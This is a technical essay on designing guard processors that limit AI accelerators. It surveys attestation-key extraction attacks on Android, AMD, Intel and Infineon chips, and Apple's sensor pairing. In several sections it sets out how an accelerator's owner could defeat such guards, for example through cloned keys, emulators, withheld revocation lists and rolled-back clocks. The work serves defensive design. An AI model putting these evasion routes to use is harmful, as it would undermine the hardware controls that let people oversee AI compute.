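Remote provisioning still depends on the phone's device key. Someone who extracted that key could create attestation keys in ordinary software and sign a request for certificates. Google's server could not distinguish this request from one sent by the real phone. An emulator with these certificates would pass the usual checks, and the attacker could keep renewing them until Google stopped issuing certificates to that device.

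This attack is harder than copying a keybox because the attacker must defeat a phone's secure hardware. How much the attacker gains depends partly on the version of Remote Key Provisioning. In the simplest version, the secure part of the main processor holds the key that signs requests. In a later one, only permanent start-up code can use the hardware's original key, and software loaded afterwards receives keys derived from it. If a software flaw exposed a derived key, an update would replace it, as with Nvidia's attestation keys.

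Google's privacy measures may make an extracted device key hard to trace. The server that checks the device's public key has no access to the attestation keys, so, according to Bires, Google cannot link an attestation key to the phone that requested it. If an attestation key appeared in suspicious places, Google could revoke it, but the attacker could request another. An unusual number of requests from one phone might still reveal the theft.

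A guard maker should therefore copy the short-lived certificates but not the anonymity. If the certificates did not identify the guard, an attacker with one device key could request a different certificate for each of 10,000 false guards, and a search for duplicates would find none. With the guard's permanent identity in every certificate, all 10,000 certificates would show the same identity. The maker could also limit how many certificates it issued to each guard.

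Short-lived certificates do not stop a genuine device from signing a false description. The security firm Guardsquare warns in *Bypassing the Key Attestation API with Remote Devices* (2026) that Remote Key Provisioning limits the relaying of attestation requests to another phone, but that some phones with start-up flaws can still be used for this.

### The changeover in 2026

The move to Remote Key Provisioning has taken longer than Google planned. Bires wrote that it would be required from Android 13. Google's current guide describes support as optional in Android 15, although A-SIT Plus says that version required it. Phones that launch with Android 16 support only the new system.

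Older phones with factory-installed keys remain in use, and an emulator with a leaked keybox can pose as one of them. A-SIT Plus suggests that services with strict security needs could accept only remotely provisioned keys, which would exclude honest owners of older phones. A guard maker could avoid this problem by giving each guard its own key from the first generation.

In February 2026, Google also began issuing remotely provisioned phones certificates under a new root key, and from 10 April those phones used only that root. Servers that had not added it by then began to reject those phones, as Bayton's *What is the key attestation root certificate change in 2026?* explains. Phones with factory-installed keys will use the old root indefinitely, so servers have to keep both. Google plans another root key designed to resist attacks by quantum computers.

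Server operators could add the new root with a software update, but an accelerator that stored only one root key in read-only memory could never accept guards certified under another. To avoid this, the designer could store digests of several root keys in the accelerator from the start, and the guard maker could keep the spare secret keys in separate vaults. If somebody stole the first root key, the maker could use a spare to sign an order that made each accelerator permanently disable the stolen one. But the maker would have to rely on the accelerators' owners to deliver that order, and a dishonest owner would withhold it.

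### A checker with no connection or clock

Besides the certificate chain, Android's library for checking attestations takes a set of trusted root keys, the serial numbers of revoked certificates and the current time. An accelerator can store the root keys from manufacture, but it has to get the revoked serial numbers and the time through equipment that the owner controls.

Android has a partial model for this situation, because phones sometimes check other devices' attestations without an internet connection. Chan, in *Store certificate revocation status locally*, describes a change that lets such a phone skip the online revocation list in any of three cases:

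- The issue date of every certificate in the chain falls within the past 32 days.
- The lowest certificate's issue date falls within the past 32 days, and those of the others within the past 72.
- The phone has checked every certificate against the list within the past 30 days and found none revoked.

If these rules governed guards, a stolen device key could be accepted for at most 32 days after the maker revoked it and stopped issuing certificates for it. A thief with the intermediate key could sign new device certificates with current dates until the intermediate certificate was 72 days old, provided the maker issued no replacement certificate for the stolen key. A checker that applied these rules would need today's date and new intermediate certificates about every ten weeks.

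An accelerator cannot rely on a clock on the circuit board for the date, because the owner could set it back. It could instead store the latest date it had received in any signed message and treat the current date as no earlier than that. Suppose it received a guard certificate on 1 March that was valid for 14 days. If the owner then extracted that guard's key and blocked any message with a later date, the accelerator would still treat the certificate as valid in December.

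Android's designers faced a related problem with security chips that have no reliable clock. Android Open Source Project's *Security-Related HALs* describes a protocol in which such a chip sends a challenge and another secure component returns an authenticated time. An accelerator could similarly send a random number to the guard's maker, which would sign the number and the current time *T* together and send them back. If the reply took *d* seconds by the accelerator's count, the true time when it arrived would lie between *T* and *T* + *d*. The accelerator could keep the initial error below a minute by rejecting replies that took longer than that.

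From then on, the accelerator could keep time with its own oscillator. If the oscillator ran 1% slow, the accelerator would be a little over three hours behind after 14 days, which is accurate enough for a two-week certificate. A loss of power would stop the count, so the accelerator would need a new time signal each time it started.

An isolated data centre could not return a reply within a minute. There, the signed guard status suggested earlier, which covers the accelerator's random number, could permit the accelerator to run for 14 days. The owner could carry the files in and out by hand. The accelerator would start counting the 14 days when it generated the number and would not keep the number after losing power, so the owner could not save a reply for later and would have to make another trip after a restart.

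Fourteen days is a compromise between security and convenience. With a shorter period, a stolen key would become useless sooner, but an outage at the maker would also stop data centres sooner. If accelerators renewed their permission halfway through, each would have a week to spare if renewal failed. At that rate, 100,000 accelerators would send only about ten requests a minute.

The table assumes that the maker has revoked a guard's key and stopped certifying it, but that the owner still uses the key in a false guard and controls every message to the accelerator.

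| What the accelerator relies on | How long the revoked key still works |
|---|---|
| A stored root key | For the accelerator's whole life |
| Revocation lists that the owner delivers | Until the owner delivers a new list, which may be never |
| Expiry dates and a clock on the circuit board | As long as the owner keeps setting the clock back |
| Expiry dates and the latest signed date it has seen | Until the owner lets a later message through |
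| Android's offline rules and a trustworthy clock | At most 32 days |
| Permission for 14 days, signed over its own random number | At most 14 days of running time |

An accelerator that relies on its owner to pass on notices of stolen keys can go on accepting a stolen key indefinitely. The owner gains nothing by blocking messages if the accelerator needs regular permission to keep running, because it stops when the messages stop.

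These periods begin only when the maker revokes the key, which it can't do until it learns of the theft. Google discovers many leaks because people share keyboxes publicly or use one key on many phones. An owner who extracted a guard's key for a private data centre would have no reason to publish it, and if the accelerators checked their guards locally, nobody outside would see that many of them were using the same key. The guard maker would see this if the accelerators had to send it requests for renewed permission. If 1,000 accelerators requested permission to work with the same guard, the maker could refuse them all and investigate. If the owner had instead extracted a separate key for each accelerator, the requests would look normal and the maker would probably keep approving them.

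## Attestation keys extracted from genuine AMD, Intel and Infineon chips

Researchers have extracted attestation keys from genuine AMD and Intel server processors, in some cases with less than $1,000 of second-hand equipment and in one case with software alone. Customers who rent servers use these keys to check that a genuine, up-to-date processor is protecting their data, so AMD and Intel had good reason to protect them well. An owner who copied the attestation key from one guard processor could use it throughout a data centre, unless each accelerator was paired with its own guard.

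### How AMD ties each key to a firmware version

SEV-SNP, AMD's current system for confidential virtual machines, first appeared in the third generation of its EPYC server chips, code-named Milan. A small security processor inside each chip signs the attestation reports. AMD has fixed flaws in this processor's firmware with updates, but a server's owner may be able to reinstall an old version and exploit its flaws.

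In AMD's earlier designs, the same key signed attestation reports for every firmware version, and the version number was only an entry in the report. An attacker could therefore install old firmware, copy the key, and sign a report that listed any version, including the newest.

SEV-SNP uses a different key for each version. Shen and Qin (2026), in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, describe how the chip derives these keys. Fuses in each chip hold a secret 256-bit number, the root seed. When the chip starts, permanent start-up code reads the root seed and repeatedly applies a hash function H, which is easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Firmware versions have numbers from 0 to 255, and the seed for version *v* is

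*T*<sub>v</sub> = H<sup>255−v</sup>(root seed)

which means that the start-up code applies H 255 − *v* times. It passes on values derived from *T*<sub>v</sub>, erases the seeds for all higher versions, and blocks any further reading of the fuses until the chip loses power.

For version 9, the start-up code applies H 246 times. Someone who took control of version 9 could apply H once more to get the seed for version 8, but would have to reverse H to get the seed for version 10. AMD's online service supplies a separate certificate for each combination of chip and version, so a customer who insists on version 10 will reject anything signed with the key for version 9.

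The full scheme repeats this calculation for three layers of software, each with its own version number. Because the keys are chained rather than unrelated, new firmware can produce the keys of older versions. AMD uses this to support attestation after a return to an earlier version.

A guard maker could use the same method to limit the damage from a flaw in old guard firmware. The accelerator would accept only recent versions, so any keys an attacker got through the old firmware would be useless. This protection depends on the root seed staying secret. Version 255 involves no hashing, so its seed is the root seed, and anyone who has it can compute the seeds for all the other versions.

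### BadFuse and the root seed

Shen and Qin recovered the root seed from Milan chips without opening the server, in an attack they call BadFuse. The attacker must have full software control of the server and be able to replace the firmware stored on its motherboard, which an operator can do through the server's remote-management controller. Shen and Qin used EPYC 7413 processors on a commercial server board and needed no laboratory equipment. They have published the code for the complete attack.

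The researchers first had to run their own code on the security processor. They did this with a technique they named MilanLaunchy, which exploits a flaw that AMD had announced in 2021 without technical details. The technique depends on a symmetric key that is the same in every Milan chip, so anyone who extracts the key from one chip has it for all of them. In response to the flaw, AMD stopped distributing firmware in the vulnerable form in 2021 and raised the version number. However, nobody can change the start-up code in a finished chip, and on Milan that code still accepts the old firmware.

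MilanLaunchy alone does not defeat the hash chain, because it gives the attacker control of only the lowest firmware version and therefore only that version's key, which a careful customer would reject. BadFuse works because AMD had blocked reads of the secret fuses but not writes. Shen and Qin got only zeros when they tried to read the fuses directly, but they found two ways to exploit the missing write protection. In the first, they made the chip accept firmware that they had signed themselves and numbered 255, for which the start-up code releases the root seed. In the second, they changed the fuses that hold the seed and inferred their original contents from the effect on the chip's keys. AMD had designed error checks that would have hindered this method, but they were switched off in the chips.

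An attacker who has the root seed can sign reports for any firmware version, including versions that AMD has not yet released. New firmware would not stop this, just as it would not stop an attacker who had stolen a fused device key from an Nvidia GPU. AMD could only have customers reject the chip's certificates, and it would first have to know which chip the seed came from.

AMD's notice about the first stage, *MilanLaunchy Firmware Loader* (May 2026), calls it a legacy attack that the company mitigated in 2021 and states that it is not possible on firmware released since then. The newer firmware protects a customer whose server runs it, but an owner who wants the key will install the old version. When Shen and Qin reported BadFuse, AMD replied that an internal expert saw no need for action, because the attacker must first use MilanLaunchy, which exploits a known flaw. That reply is hard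 to reconcile with the purpose of the hash chain, which AMD added for cases in which an attacker controls old firmware.

Shen and Qin claim the result only for Milan. AMD's later Zen 4 and Zen 5 chips also check the firmware after decrypting it, which blocks MilanLaunchy. To prevent BadFuse, Shen and Qin recommend write-protecting the seed's fuses and making error checks mandatory. They also suggest mixing a digest of the firmware's contents into each key, much as Nvidia does. Modified firmware would then produce the wrong key even if it had a high version number. But AMD could no longer support attestation for earlier versions or issue several releases under one version number.

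### Earlier attacks on AMD chips

Robert Buhren and his colleagues had extracted AMD's keys twice before. In 2019 they showed how to copy the earlier design's fixed key by rolling the chip back to old firmware, a weakness the hash chain was meant to remove. In 2021 they briefly disturbed a chip's supply voltage as it started, which made it skip a signature check and load their own firmware with the highest version number. According to Shen and Qin, this exposed the secrets of three generations of chips, including Milan. The attacker had to open the server and attach equipment to the motherboard, whereas BadFuse obtains the same root seed without either step.

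After the voltage attack, a researcher, Payapilly, proposed that cloud providers compare the key in each attestation with a list of the keys in their own servers. TechRadar's *There's a problem with AMD EPYC processors* reported that Buhren confirmed the workaround was effective, but stressed that it did not mitigate the original attack and that customers would have to trust their provider. A list kept by the provider would not help with guard processors, because the provider may be the one using the false guards. An outside body would have to keep the list, as in the registry that Aarne and Petrie propose.

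AMD sometimes fixes physical attacks even though it does not promise protection against them. AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* (August 2026) describes another attack reported by Shen, in which someone with physical access could run code on the security processor. AMD said the attack was outside its threat model, the set of attackers it designs against, but still supplied fixes, the first of which appeared nine months before the announcement.

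The fix for Milan did not raise the boot loader's version number, so that layer of the hash chain produces the same values before and after the update. An attacker who had already copied its seed could keep using it. A guard maker who adopted AMD's scheme would need to raise the version number with every security fix, or the accelerator could not use the key to tell repaired guards from vulnerable ones.

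### Intel keys recovered from memory traffic

On Intel servers, SGX protects an individual program and TDX protects a whole virtual machine. Both encrypt what the processor writes to the server's memory modules. In autumn 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech and Purdue University extracted Intel attestation keys by recording this encrypted traffic with an interposer, a small circuit that sits between a memory module and its slot.

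Intel's server chips encrypt memory deterministically, so the same data at the same address always produces the same ciphertext. An observer can therefore recognise repeated values and match them to known data without breaking the encryption. The observer can then work out the secret key from the pattern of memory reads while the processor computes a signature. Intel's earlier SGX chips for personal computers used stronger memory encryption but could protect only 512 megabytes, whereas the server version can protect up to a terabyte.

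The researchers' first attack, WireTap, worked on older servers with DDR4 memory. SecurityWeek's *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security* reported that the interposer cost less than $1,000 in second-hand parts and that the attack yielded the key that signs SGX reports. According to a forum post, *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, the attack took less than 45 minutes. The researchers used a forged attestation to join the test network of Secret Network, a blockchain system that runs programs on protected hardware, and received a secret shared only with trusted machines. In a statement quoted by The Hacker News (2025), they said the stolen key allowed a hacker to "masquerade as genuine SGX hardware".

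WireTap's successor, TEE.fail, works on current servers with DDR5 memory and also defeats TDX. Earlier work had put the cost of the equipment for such an attack at about $170,000, according to *Poster* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026), a conference summary of the research. The researchers built theirs for less than $1,000, using tweezers, a simple soldering iron and an outdated logic analyser, an instrument that records digital signals. The attacker must also control the server's operating system, as its owner normally does. The attack takes three minutes, according to a press account quoted in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (Schneier, 2025).

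Chuang and colleagues extracted a provisioning certification key from a machine that Intel's service rated as fully up to date. This key corresponds to a guard's device key, because it belongs to one processor and certifies the keys that sign that processor's reports. Anyone who holds it can create new signing keys in ordinary software and issue reports that any unprotected program is running under SGX or TDX.

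Chuang and colleagues also attacked AMD's newest chips, which use its Zen 5 design. AMD had added a feature that hides encrypted memory from the server's own software, but it doesn't stop an interposer from reading the memory traffic directly. On these chips, the team recovered a signing key belonging to a program inside a confidential virtual machine, but did not extract AMD's attestation key.

In a further test, they took a secret directly from Secret Network's program on an Intel server, without using the attestation key. An owner might similarly read a guard's link keys from its memory, without needing to copy the guard's identity. A guard designer can prevent this by keeping all secret keys inside the chip. A small guard that only checked signatures and supplied link keys might need no external memory. The flexHEG guard is also meant to repeat some of the accelerator's calculations,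 so it would probably need memory modules, but its keys would not have to be stored there.

### A genuine GPU report from another computer

In TEE.fail, Chuang and colleagues passed Nvidia's checks without extracting a key from an Nvidia GPU. They obtained a genuine attestation from a GPU in a different computer and presented it as their own, while their workload ran on unprotected hardware. They demonstrated this on two applications built with dstack, Phala Network's toolkit for running programs in TDX virtual machines. One of the applications was an interface to a large language model.

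A GPU's signed report shows that a genuine GPU answered the challenge, but not that this GPU is attached to the virtual machine that will receive the customer's data. The customer relies on software in the virtual machine to confirm the attachment, and on the host processor's attestation to show that this software is unaltered. An attacker who can forge the host's attestation can alter the software to present a report from any genuine GPU it can query. In the terms used for guard processors, this attack combines an emulator of the host with a relay to a genuine GPU.

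Gu and colleagues point out that Nvidia's confidential computing requires a protected virtual machine on the host, and that any compromise of that machine also undermines the GPU's protection. The GPU's own key may be much harder to extract. Gu and colleagues expect that opening the chip package would be difficult and likely to damage the chip permanently. But the attacker did not need that key, because a key from the host processor was available for less than $1,000.

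An inspector of guarded accelerators could make the same mistake by relying on host software to identify which guard serves which accelerator. An owner with a forged host attestation could present reports from guards in another room. The four-message exchange described earlier does not depend on the host, but the inspector would still have to get the result from the accelerator itself, in a report signed with its key.

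### Why the makers did not repair the chips

Neither Intel nor AMD promised to fix the memory attacks. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) says such physical attacks remain out of scope. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) gives the same reason for planning no mitigation. According to Chuang and colleagues, Intel has also indicated that an update cannot repair the memory encryption in current processors.

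This position makes some sense for cloud computing, where the customer wants protection from other customers, intruders and the provider's software, and expects the provider to keep physical attackers out of the building. Chuang and colleagues found that some blockchain services used the same technology but admitted any machine with a valid attestation, wherever it was and whoever owned it. Guard processors would face a similar problem, since their adversary is the server's owner.

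Intel advises anyone who relies on its attestations to understand how the servers are physically protected. Owners can help by identifying which processors they hold. Chuang and colleagues report that after TEE.fail, several blockchain services began to check that a server is in a trusted data centre, or to accept only processors on an approved list. A list restricts which identities an emulator can use, but a clone of an approved processor would still pass. A location check depends on the data centre's operator being honest.

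Intel revoked the key that the researchers had used in a public bot to produce forged attestations. It asked customers to download revocation lists issued after 9 November 2025, 12 days after the attack's disclosure, so that the forgeries would be rejected. However, Intel warned that the sample checking program distributed with the bot used a stored copy of the old list and would continue to accept them. An accelerator would also continue to accept forgeries made with a revoked key if its owner withheld new revocation lists from it.

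### Two cloned security keys

Some of the best evidence on small, well-protected chips comes from security keys, the USB devices used to log in to websites. A security key holds a separate secret key for each account and proves its presence by signing a random challenge. Its main chip is a secure element, a processor designed to protect secrets from an attacker who can examine it in a laboratory. A guard processor would need the same kind of protection.

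In January 2021, Victor Lomné and Thomas Roche of NinjaLab, a French security company, described in *A Side Journey to Titan* how they had cloned a Google Titan security key. They opened the device and its NXP chip and recorded the chip's electromagnetic signals as it signed. After about 6,000 signatures, they could calculate the secret key for one account. The attack required about ten hours with the device and roughly €10,000 of equipment. An attacker with that secret key could impersonate the Titan for that account, but would also need the user's password. NXP confirmed that the flaw affected several of its older chips.

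In September 2024, Roche reported a similar attack, called EUCLEAK, on the YubiKey 5, which contains a chip from the German company Infineon. The time taken by one arithmetic step in Infineon's signing software varied slightly with a secret number, and the chip's electromagnetic signals revealed the variation. The attack required about €11,000 of equipment and a few minutes with the device, followed by a longer calculation. Infineon prepared a corrected version of its software.

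Yubico, which makes the YubiKey, had already replaced Infineon's software with its own in new devices from May 2024. Yubico designed the YubiKey so that nobody could change its firmware after sale. This prevents tampering, but it meant that existing devices kept the flaw. A guard maker would face the same choice. Allowing firmware updates would let it repair guards that leak their keys, but would also give it another signing key to protect.

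Yubico also acknowledged that an attacker could use EUCLEAK to copy an attestation key and build a fake YubiKey with it. The fake would pass the checks of organisations that accept only particular models of security key. Security keys normally share an attestation key across a batch, as older Android phones do, so the copied key would not distinguish the fake from genuine devices in the same batch.

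In both projects, the researchers prepared their attack using programmable smart cards with closely related chips. They could load their own secret keys onto these cards, run them thousands of times, and check whether their calculations gave the right answer. An accelerator's owner could do the same if the guard's maker also sold the chip for other purposes, and would then waste fewer genuine guards on failed attempts.

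### What certification missed

The flexHEG reports suggest certification as a way to build confidence in guard processors. Infineon's chips had been certified many times under the Common Criteria, an international scheme in which independent laboratories examine security products and try to attack them. According to Roche, the flaw behind EUCLEAK had gone unnoticed for 14 years and through about 80 evaluations at the scheme's highest levels.

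If each of the 80 evaluations had an independent 5% chance of finding the flaw, the chance that all of them would miss it is 0.95⁸⁰, or about 1.7%. The chance per evaluation was therefore probably much lower than 5%, or the evaluations were not independent. The laboratories examined products that shared the same software and would have used many of the same tests, so the others could easily miss a weakness that one overlooked.

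A certificate still has some value. A maker whose chip must withstand a laboratory attack will probably remove weaknesses that are easier to exploit, such as an unencrypted key in a phone's storage. The Titan and YubiKey attacks each required specialist skills and more than €10,000 of equipment, which would deter many thieves but not a company or state that hoped to run thousands of accelerators without restrictions.

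Certification can also delay fixes, because a certificate covers a particular version of a product. When Roche published EUCLEAK, Infineon had a corrected library, but as far as he knew it had not yet passed a Common Criteria evaluation. If accelerators accepted only certified guard firmware, the maker would have to leave known flaws in place until the laboratory finished evaluating the corrected version, or allow an exception for urgent fixes.

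The open designs that Petrie and Aarne want would let many more people look for such flaws. Infineon kept its library secret, and although Roche still found the fault, the secrecy may have discouraged others from looking. Publishing the design alone would not be enough, since a timing flaw may appear only when someone measures the finished chip. A guard programme could also offer sample chips and rewards to outside researchers, both before and after the guards are in use.

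### Detecting a clone

Many security keys guard against copying by including a counter in each signed answer. The counter goes up every time the key signs, and the website treats an answer as suspicious if its number is not higher than the last one received. Suppose a thief copies a key when its counter is at 40 and uses the copy once, sending the number 41. When the owner next logs in, the genuine key also sends 41, so the website can tell that two devices are using the same secret.

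The NinjaLab researchers recommended this check to limit the harm from a cloned Titan. It doesn't prevent the thief's first login, and it works only if the genuine device is used to sign in again afterwards. Under the standards, each website decides what to do about a suspicious number, and a website that ignores it gets no protection.

An accelerator's owner can easily evade such a counter. After copying a guard's key, the owner can leave the original guard unused and give 5,000 accelerators an emulator each. Every emulator keeps its own count, so each accelerator receives a number that rises normally. The counts would reveal the copying only if two emulators reported to the same accelerator, or if somebody combined the accelerators' records.

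Looking for the same identity in two places also depends on shared records. Suppose one agency records a guard's identity in Singapore, and another records the same identity in Dubai that afternoon. Each agency has seen a valid guard and has no reason for suspicion until the two compare records.

Such comparisons can easily fail to happen under Intel's system, because a customer can check an attestation with certificates and lists stored on its own computers, and Intel does not necessarily learn about the check. Intel knew about the TEE.fail bot because the researchers told it and made the bot public. For other thefts, it asks anyone who suspects misuse of a genuine key to report it.

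A guard maker could try to detect clones by sending each guard a new random number at every certificate renewal and requiring the guard to return it at the next. If two copies renewed separately, the first would receive a new number and the second would return the old one, and the maker would know that the guard had been copied. But the owner could connect all the emulators to one computer that renewed the certificate once and shared the result, so the maker would see only one guard renewing normally.

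The maker could detect this arrangement by counting the accelerators that name the same guard, provided that each accelerator signs its own request. But if a thief copies a single guard's key and destroys the original, there are no duplicates to count as long as the copy stays with one accelerator. One of the BadFuse methods has the same effect as destroying the original, because it changes the chip's root seed while recovering the seed's original value.

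### Enclosures and physically unclonable functions

An enclosure that erases keys when someone opens it could have stopped several of these attacks, because the researchers had to insert a circuit beside a memory module, attach wires to a motherboard, or hold a probe close to a chip. If the guard and its memory were inside a flexHEG enclosure, an attacker would first have to get through the walls without triggering the erasure.

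The chip itself can also contain a physically unclonable function (PUF), the kind of circuit considered earlier for the walls of a flexHEG enclosure. Many memory cells, for example, tend to start up with the same value each time, and the pattern of zeros and ones differs from chip to chip. The chip can recreate its key from this pattern when needed, so it does not have to keep the key in fuses while the power is off.

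The table considers whether each method would have helped against the attacks already described, assuming that the rest of the design stayed the same.

| Attack | Enclosure that erases keys | Key from a PUF |
|---|---|---|
| BadFuse on AMD's Milan chips | No help, because the attacker uses only software | Blocks the method that alters the seed's fuses, but not the one that installs false firmware |
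| Voltage attack on AMD chips, 2021 | Attacker must open it first | No help, because the false firmware receives the seed |
| WireTap and TEE.fail | Attacker must open it first, if the memory is inside | No help, because the attacker observes the key in use |
| Titan and YubiKey clones | Attacker must open it first, unless the signals pass through the walls | No help, because the attacker observes the key in use |

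An enclosure that must respond to tampering while unplugged needs a battery, and when the battery runs down, either an honest owner's guard loses its keys or the protection lapses. Erasing the keys after a failed attempt also affects only that guard, so the owner can try again on another. If an owner had a 5% chance of getting a key out of each guard, 50 guards would give about a 92% chance of at least one success, which would be enough in a system without pairing.

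A PUF's output varies slightly because temperature, voltage and age change some of the bits. The chip therefore has to store correction data to recover the key, and the designer must ensure that this data does not reveal too much about the key. The maker must still register or certify each chip's public key at the factory, and a checker could not tell whether the key behind a false entry came from a PUF.

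The word "unclonable" refers to the physical circuit, not the key. Clemens Helfmeier and colleagues at the Technical University of Berlin showed in *Cloning Physically Unclonable Functions* (2013) that even the circuit's behaviour can sometimes be copied. They measured the start-up pattern of one chip's memory, then used a focused ion beam, a tool for editing circuits, to alter a second chip until it produced the same pattern. Someone building a counterfeit guard processor would not need the ion beam, because an emulator could use the recovered key directly.

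## Apple's factory pairing of sensors and processors

An extracted guard key is much less useful if only one accelerator will accept it. Apple has restricted keys in this way since 2013, when it put the Touch ID fingerprint sensor in the home button of the iPhone 5s. The phone compares fingerprints in the Secure Enclave, a small security processor in the same chip as the main processor. If the Enclave accepted scans from any sensor, a thief could replace the real one with a device that sent a recorded scan of the owner's fingerprint.

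### One key for one sensor

Scans travel from the sensor to the Enclave through the main processor, which can forward them but not read them. In its platform security guide, Apple (2026) explains that each built-in sensor and its Enclave receive a shared random key at the factory, and that this key is different for every sensor. The two use it to agree on a session key. If *K* is the shared key, *r*<sub>E</sub> a fresh random value from the Enclave and *r*<sub>S</sub> one from the sensor, the exchange amounts to this:

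Enclave to sensor: Wrap(*K*, *r*<sub>E</sub>)

Sensor to Enclave: Wrap(*K*, *r*<sub>S</sub>)

Wrap is AES key wrapping, a standard way to encrypt one key with another that also lets the recipient detect whether the sender used the wrong key. The two random values establish the session key, which encrypts and authenticates the scans. Apple has long used this method. MacRumors' *Touch ID and A7 Secure Enclave Detailed in Updated Apple Security Document* (2014) quotes almost the same description from an early edition of the guide.

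Suppose a repairer swaps the sensors of two working iPhones. The first phone's Enclave still has *K*₁, but its new sensor has *K*₂, so neither can unwrap the other's random value and they cannot establish a session key. The exchange fails just as it would with a counterfeit sensor, even though Apple made both sensors.

The guide mentions a shared factory key only for fingerprint sensors. For face recognition, Apple says the camera digitally signs its images and depth maps before sending them to the Enclave, and projects a pattern of dots specific to the device. If the camera uses public-key signatures, the Enclave would need a record of its own camera's public key to reject a genuine camera from another phone.

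Apple has also paired the Enclave with a storage chip. On older phones, the Enclave stored its secrets in a simple memory chip, and only the wiring prevented other components from reading it. The accelerator in flexHEG's interlock design has similarly weak protection. Since the A12 processor, Apple has used a storage chip that has its own unique key and communicates with the Enclave over an encrypted and authenticated connection. Newer versions of this chip count wrong passcodes and erase the protected data after too many.

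### Three things an accelerator could store

An accelerator could recognise its guard by storing a symmetric key shared with the guard, a digest of the guard's public key, or the root public key of the guard's maker. These options differ in how much a thief gains from extracting one key.

A shared symmetric key needs only 32 bytes of storage and simple circuits, but it puts the same secret in two chips, so an owner can attack whichever is weaker. The guard may be a small chip built to resist laboratory attacks, while the accelerator is a very large chip built for speed. An owner who read *K* from the accelerator could build a false guard without touching the genuine one. Or the owner could leave the genuine guard in place, record its exchange with the accelerator, unwrap both random values and work out the session key. With the two-way exchange described earlier, even someone who had both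 device keys could not work out the link key from a recording, because it also depends on one-off secrets that neither chip sends.

The factory also has to get the same key into both chips. Apple says that since the A9 processor, the Enclave has generated its main device secret internally during manufacture, so neither Apple nor its suppliers can store a copy. But a shared key cannot stay inside one chip. If a factory computer generated the keys, a thief who copied its files could clone every guard. Instead, the two chips could agree on a key over the wires between them during assembly. The factory would then have no key files to steal, but it would still have to make sure that both chips were genuine.

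The maker can avoid most of these problems by writing a digest of the guard's public key into the accelerator's fuses, which are bits that can change from 0 to 1 but not back. Each time the accelerator starts, it computes the digest of the public key that the guard presents, compares it with the fuses, and then checks the guard's signature. An owner who reads the fuses learns nothing secret. If each guard generates its own device key, the factory has no secrets to protect for the pairing, but it must control what its staff write to the fuses. A bribed worker could write the digest of a thief's key, making an accelerator that obeys the thief's false guard.

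A digest is also safer than a symmetric key if the designer forgets to block further writing to the fuses, as AMD did with those exploited in BadFuse. An owner who could set every fuse in a symmetric key to 1 would know the key and could give it to a false guard. If the owner set every fuse in a digest to 1, the accelerator would accept only a public key whose digest was all ones, which nobody could feasibly find. Changing only some fuses would not help much, because a 384-bit digest already has about 192 ones that the owner cannot undo. A substitute key's digest would need ones in all the same places, which would be true of about one random key in 2¹⁹².

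Apple uses a root key to pair Macs with an external keyboard that has a fingerprint sensor. Apple's *Magic Keyboard with Touch ID* describes how the keyboard and a Mac exchange public keys certified under an Apple root, attest to their identities, and rely on the stored identities for later connections. Any such keyboard can work with any Mac that has an Apple processor, though only one at a time, and the user can pair it again without sending it to Apple. Some operations also require the user to confirm the pairing by pressing the Mac's power button twice. This can stop a remote intruder who controls the Mac, but it would not stop the owner of a guarded accelerator, who could press any button on it.

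An accelerator that stored only a root key would be as flexible as the Mac. An operator could replace a broken guard with any spare, but a key extracted from one guard would work with every accelerator that trusted the same root.

| What the accelerator stores | What a false guard needs | Whether one extracted key works elsewhere | What the factory must keep secret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Symmetric key shared with its guard | That key, from either chip or from factory records | No | Every shared key, unless the chips agree on it themselves |
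| Digest of its guard's public key | That guard's device key | No | Nothing, if guards generate their own keys |
| Root public key | Any certified guard's device key, or a key that can certify new ones | Yes, until the accelerator receives a revocation | The keys that certify guards |

Pairing by digest would complicate assembly, because the guard and the accelerator would probably come from different factories. The guard's maker could send its public keys ahead, and the accelerator's maker could write one into each chip before shipping it. Each accelerator would then leave the factory accepting only one guard. However, the assembler would have to match each guard to its accelerator, and swapping two guards would produce two boards that did not work.

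### Error 53

Pairing can interfere with repairs, as some iPhone owners discovered in early 2016. Independent shops had replaced their broken home buttons with ones whose sensors did not match the phones' Enclaves. When the owners later updated or restored the operating system, the phones displayed "Error 53" and stopped working. Apple first defended the pairing check as a security measure. In February it apologised, said it had intended the check as a factory test, and released software that made the phones work again but left Touch ID disabled. In 2018 an Australian court fined Apple A$9 million for telling customers that they had lost their right to a remedy because a third party had repaired their phones.

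Apple could relax the check because an iPhone's owner can still unlock it with a passcode. If an accelerator could run without its guard, its owner would have a reason to break the guard, so a failed guard has to stop the accelerator even if the owner is honest. Error 53 appeared only when owners installed new software, sometimes long after the repair. If a guard maker added a stricter pairing check through an update, every mismatched board in a data centre could stop on the same day.

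Apple later made repairs easier but still influenced which parts a phone would fully accept. In 2022 it began selling parts and tools to iPhone owners, who had to run a configuration step to link some new parts to the phone. In April 2024, according to Pixel Envy's *Apple Says Used iPhone Parts Will Be Permitted in Device Repairs*, Apple said that used genuine parts would work as fully as new ones and that phones would soon calibrate parts themselves. It also planned to restrict parts taken from phones that had Activation Lock, an anti-theft feature, switched on. Pixel Envy called this restriction a good use of pairing but suspected that Apple had designed the plan to challenge a new law in Oregon.

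### Laws against parts pairing

The Oregon Legislative Assembly's *Senate Bill 1596* (2024) defines parts pairing as a manufacturer's use of software to identify component parts through a unique identifier. The definition clearly covers a phone that checks its screen's serial number, but it is less clear whether it covers a fingerprint sensor that fails because it has the wrong secret key.

Oregon's ban on parts pairing applies to consumer electronics first made and first sold or used in the state after 1 January 2025. A manufacturer may not use pairing to block a working replacement part, even one it has not approved. It also may not use pairing to reduce a device's performance or to display misleading warnings about unidentified parts that the owner cannot immediately dismiss. The law makes no exception for biometric sensors.

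Apple opposed the bill, saying it would create safety and security problems, according to MacRumors' *Oregon's New Right to Repair Law Bans 'Parts Pairing' Restrictions* (2024). Apple had supported a California repair bill the year before, but that bill did not deal with parts pairing (VanderHart, 2024).

Oregon's ban is in force, but the attorney general can act only on violations that occur on or after 1 July 2027, by seeking an injunction or a penalty of up to $1,000 a day. The Oregon Legislative Assembly's *Senate Bill 550* (2025) added electric wheelchairs and related equipment to the law but did not change the restrictions on pairing.

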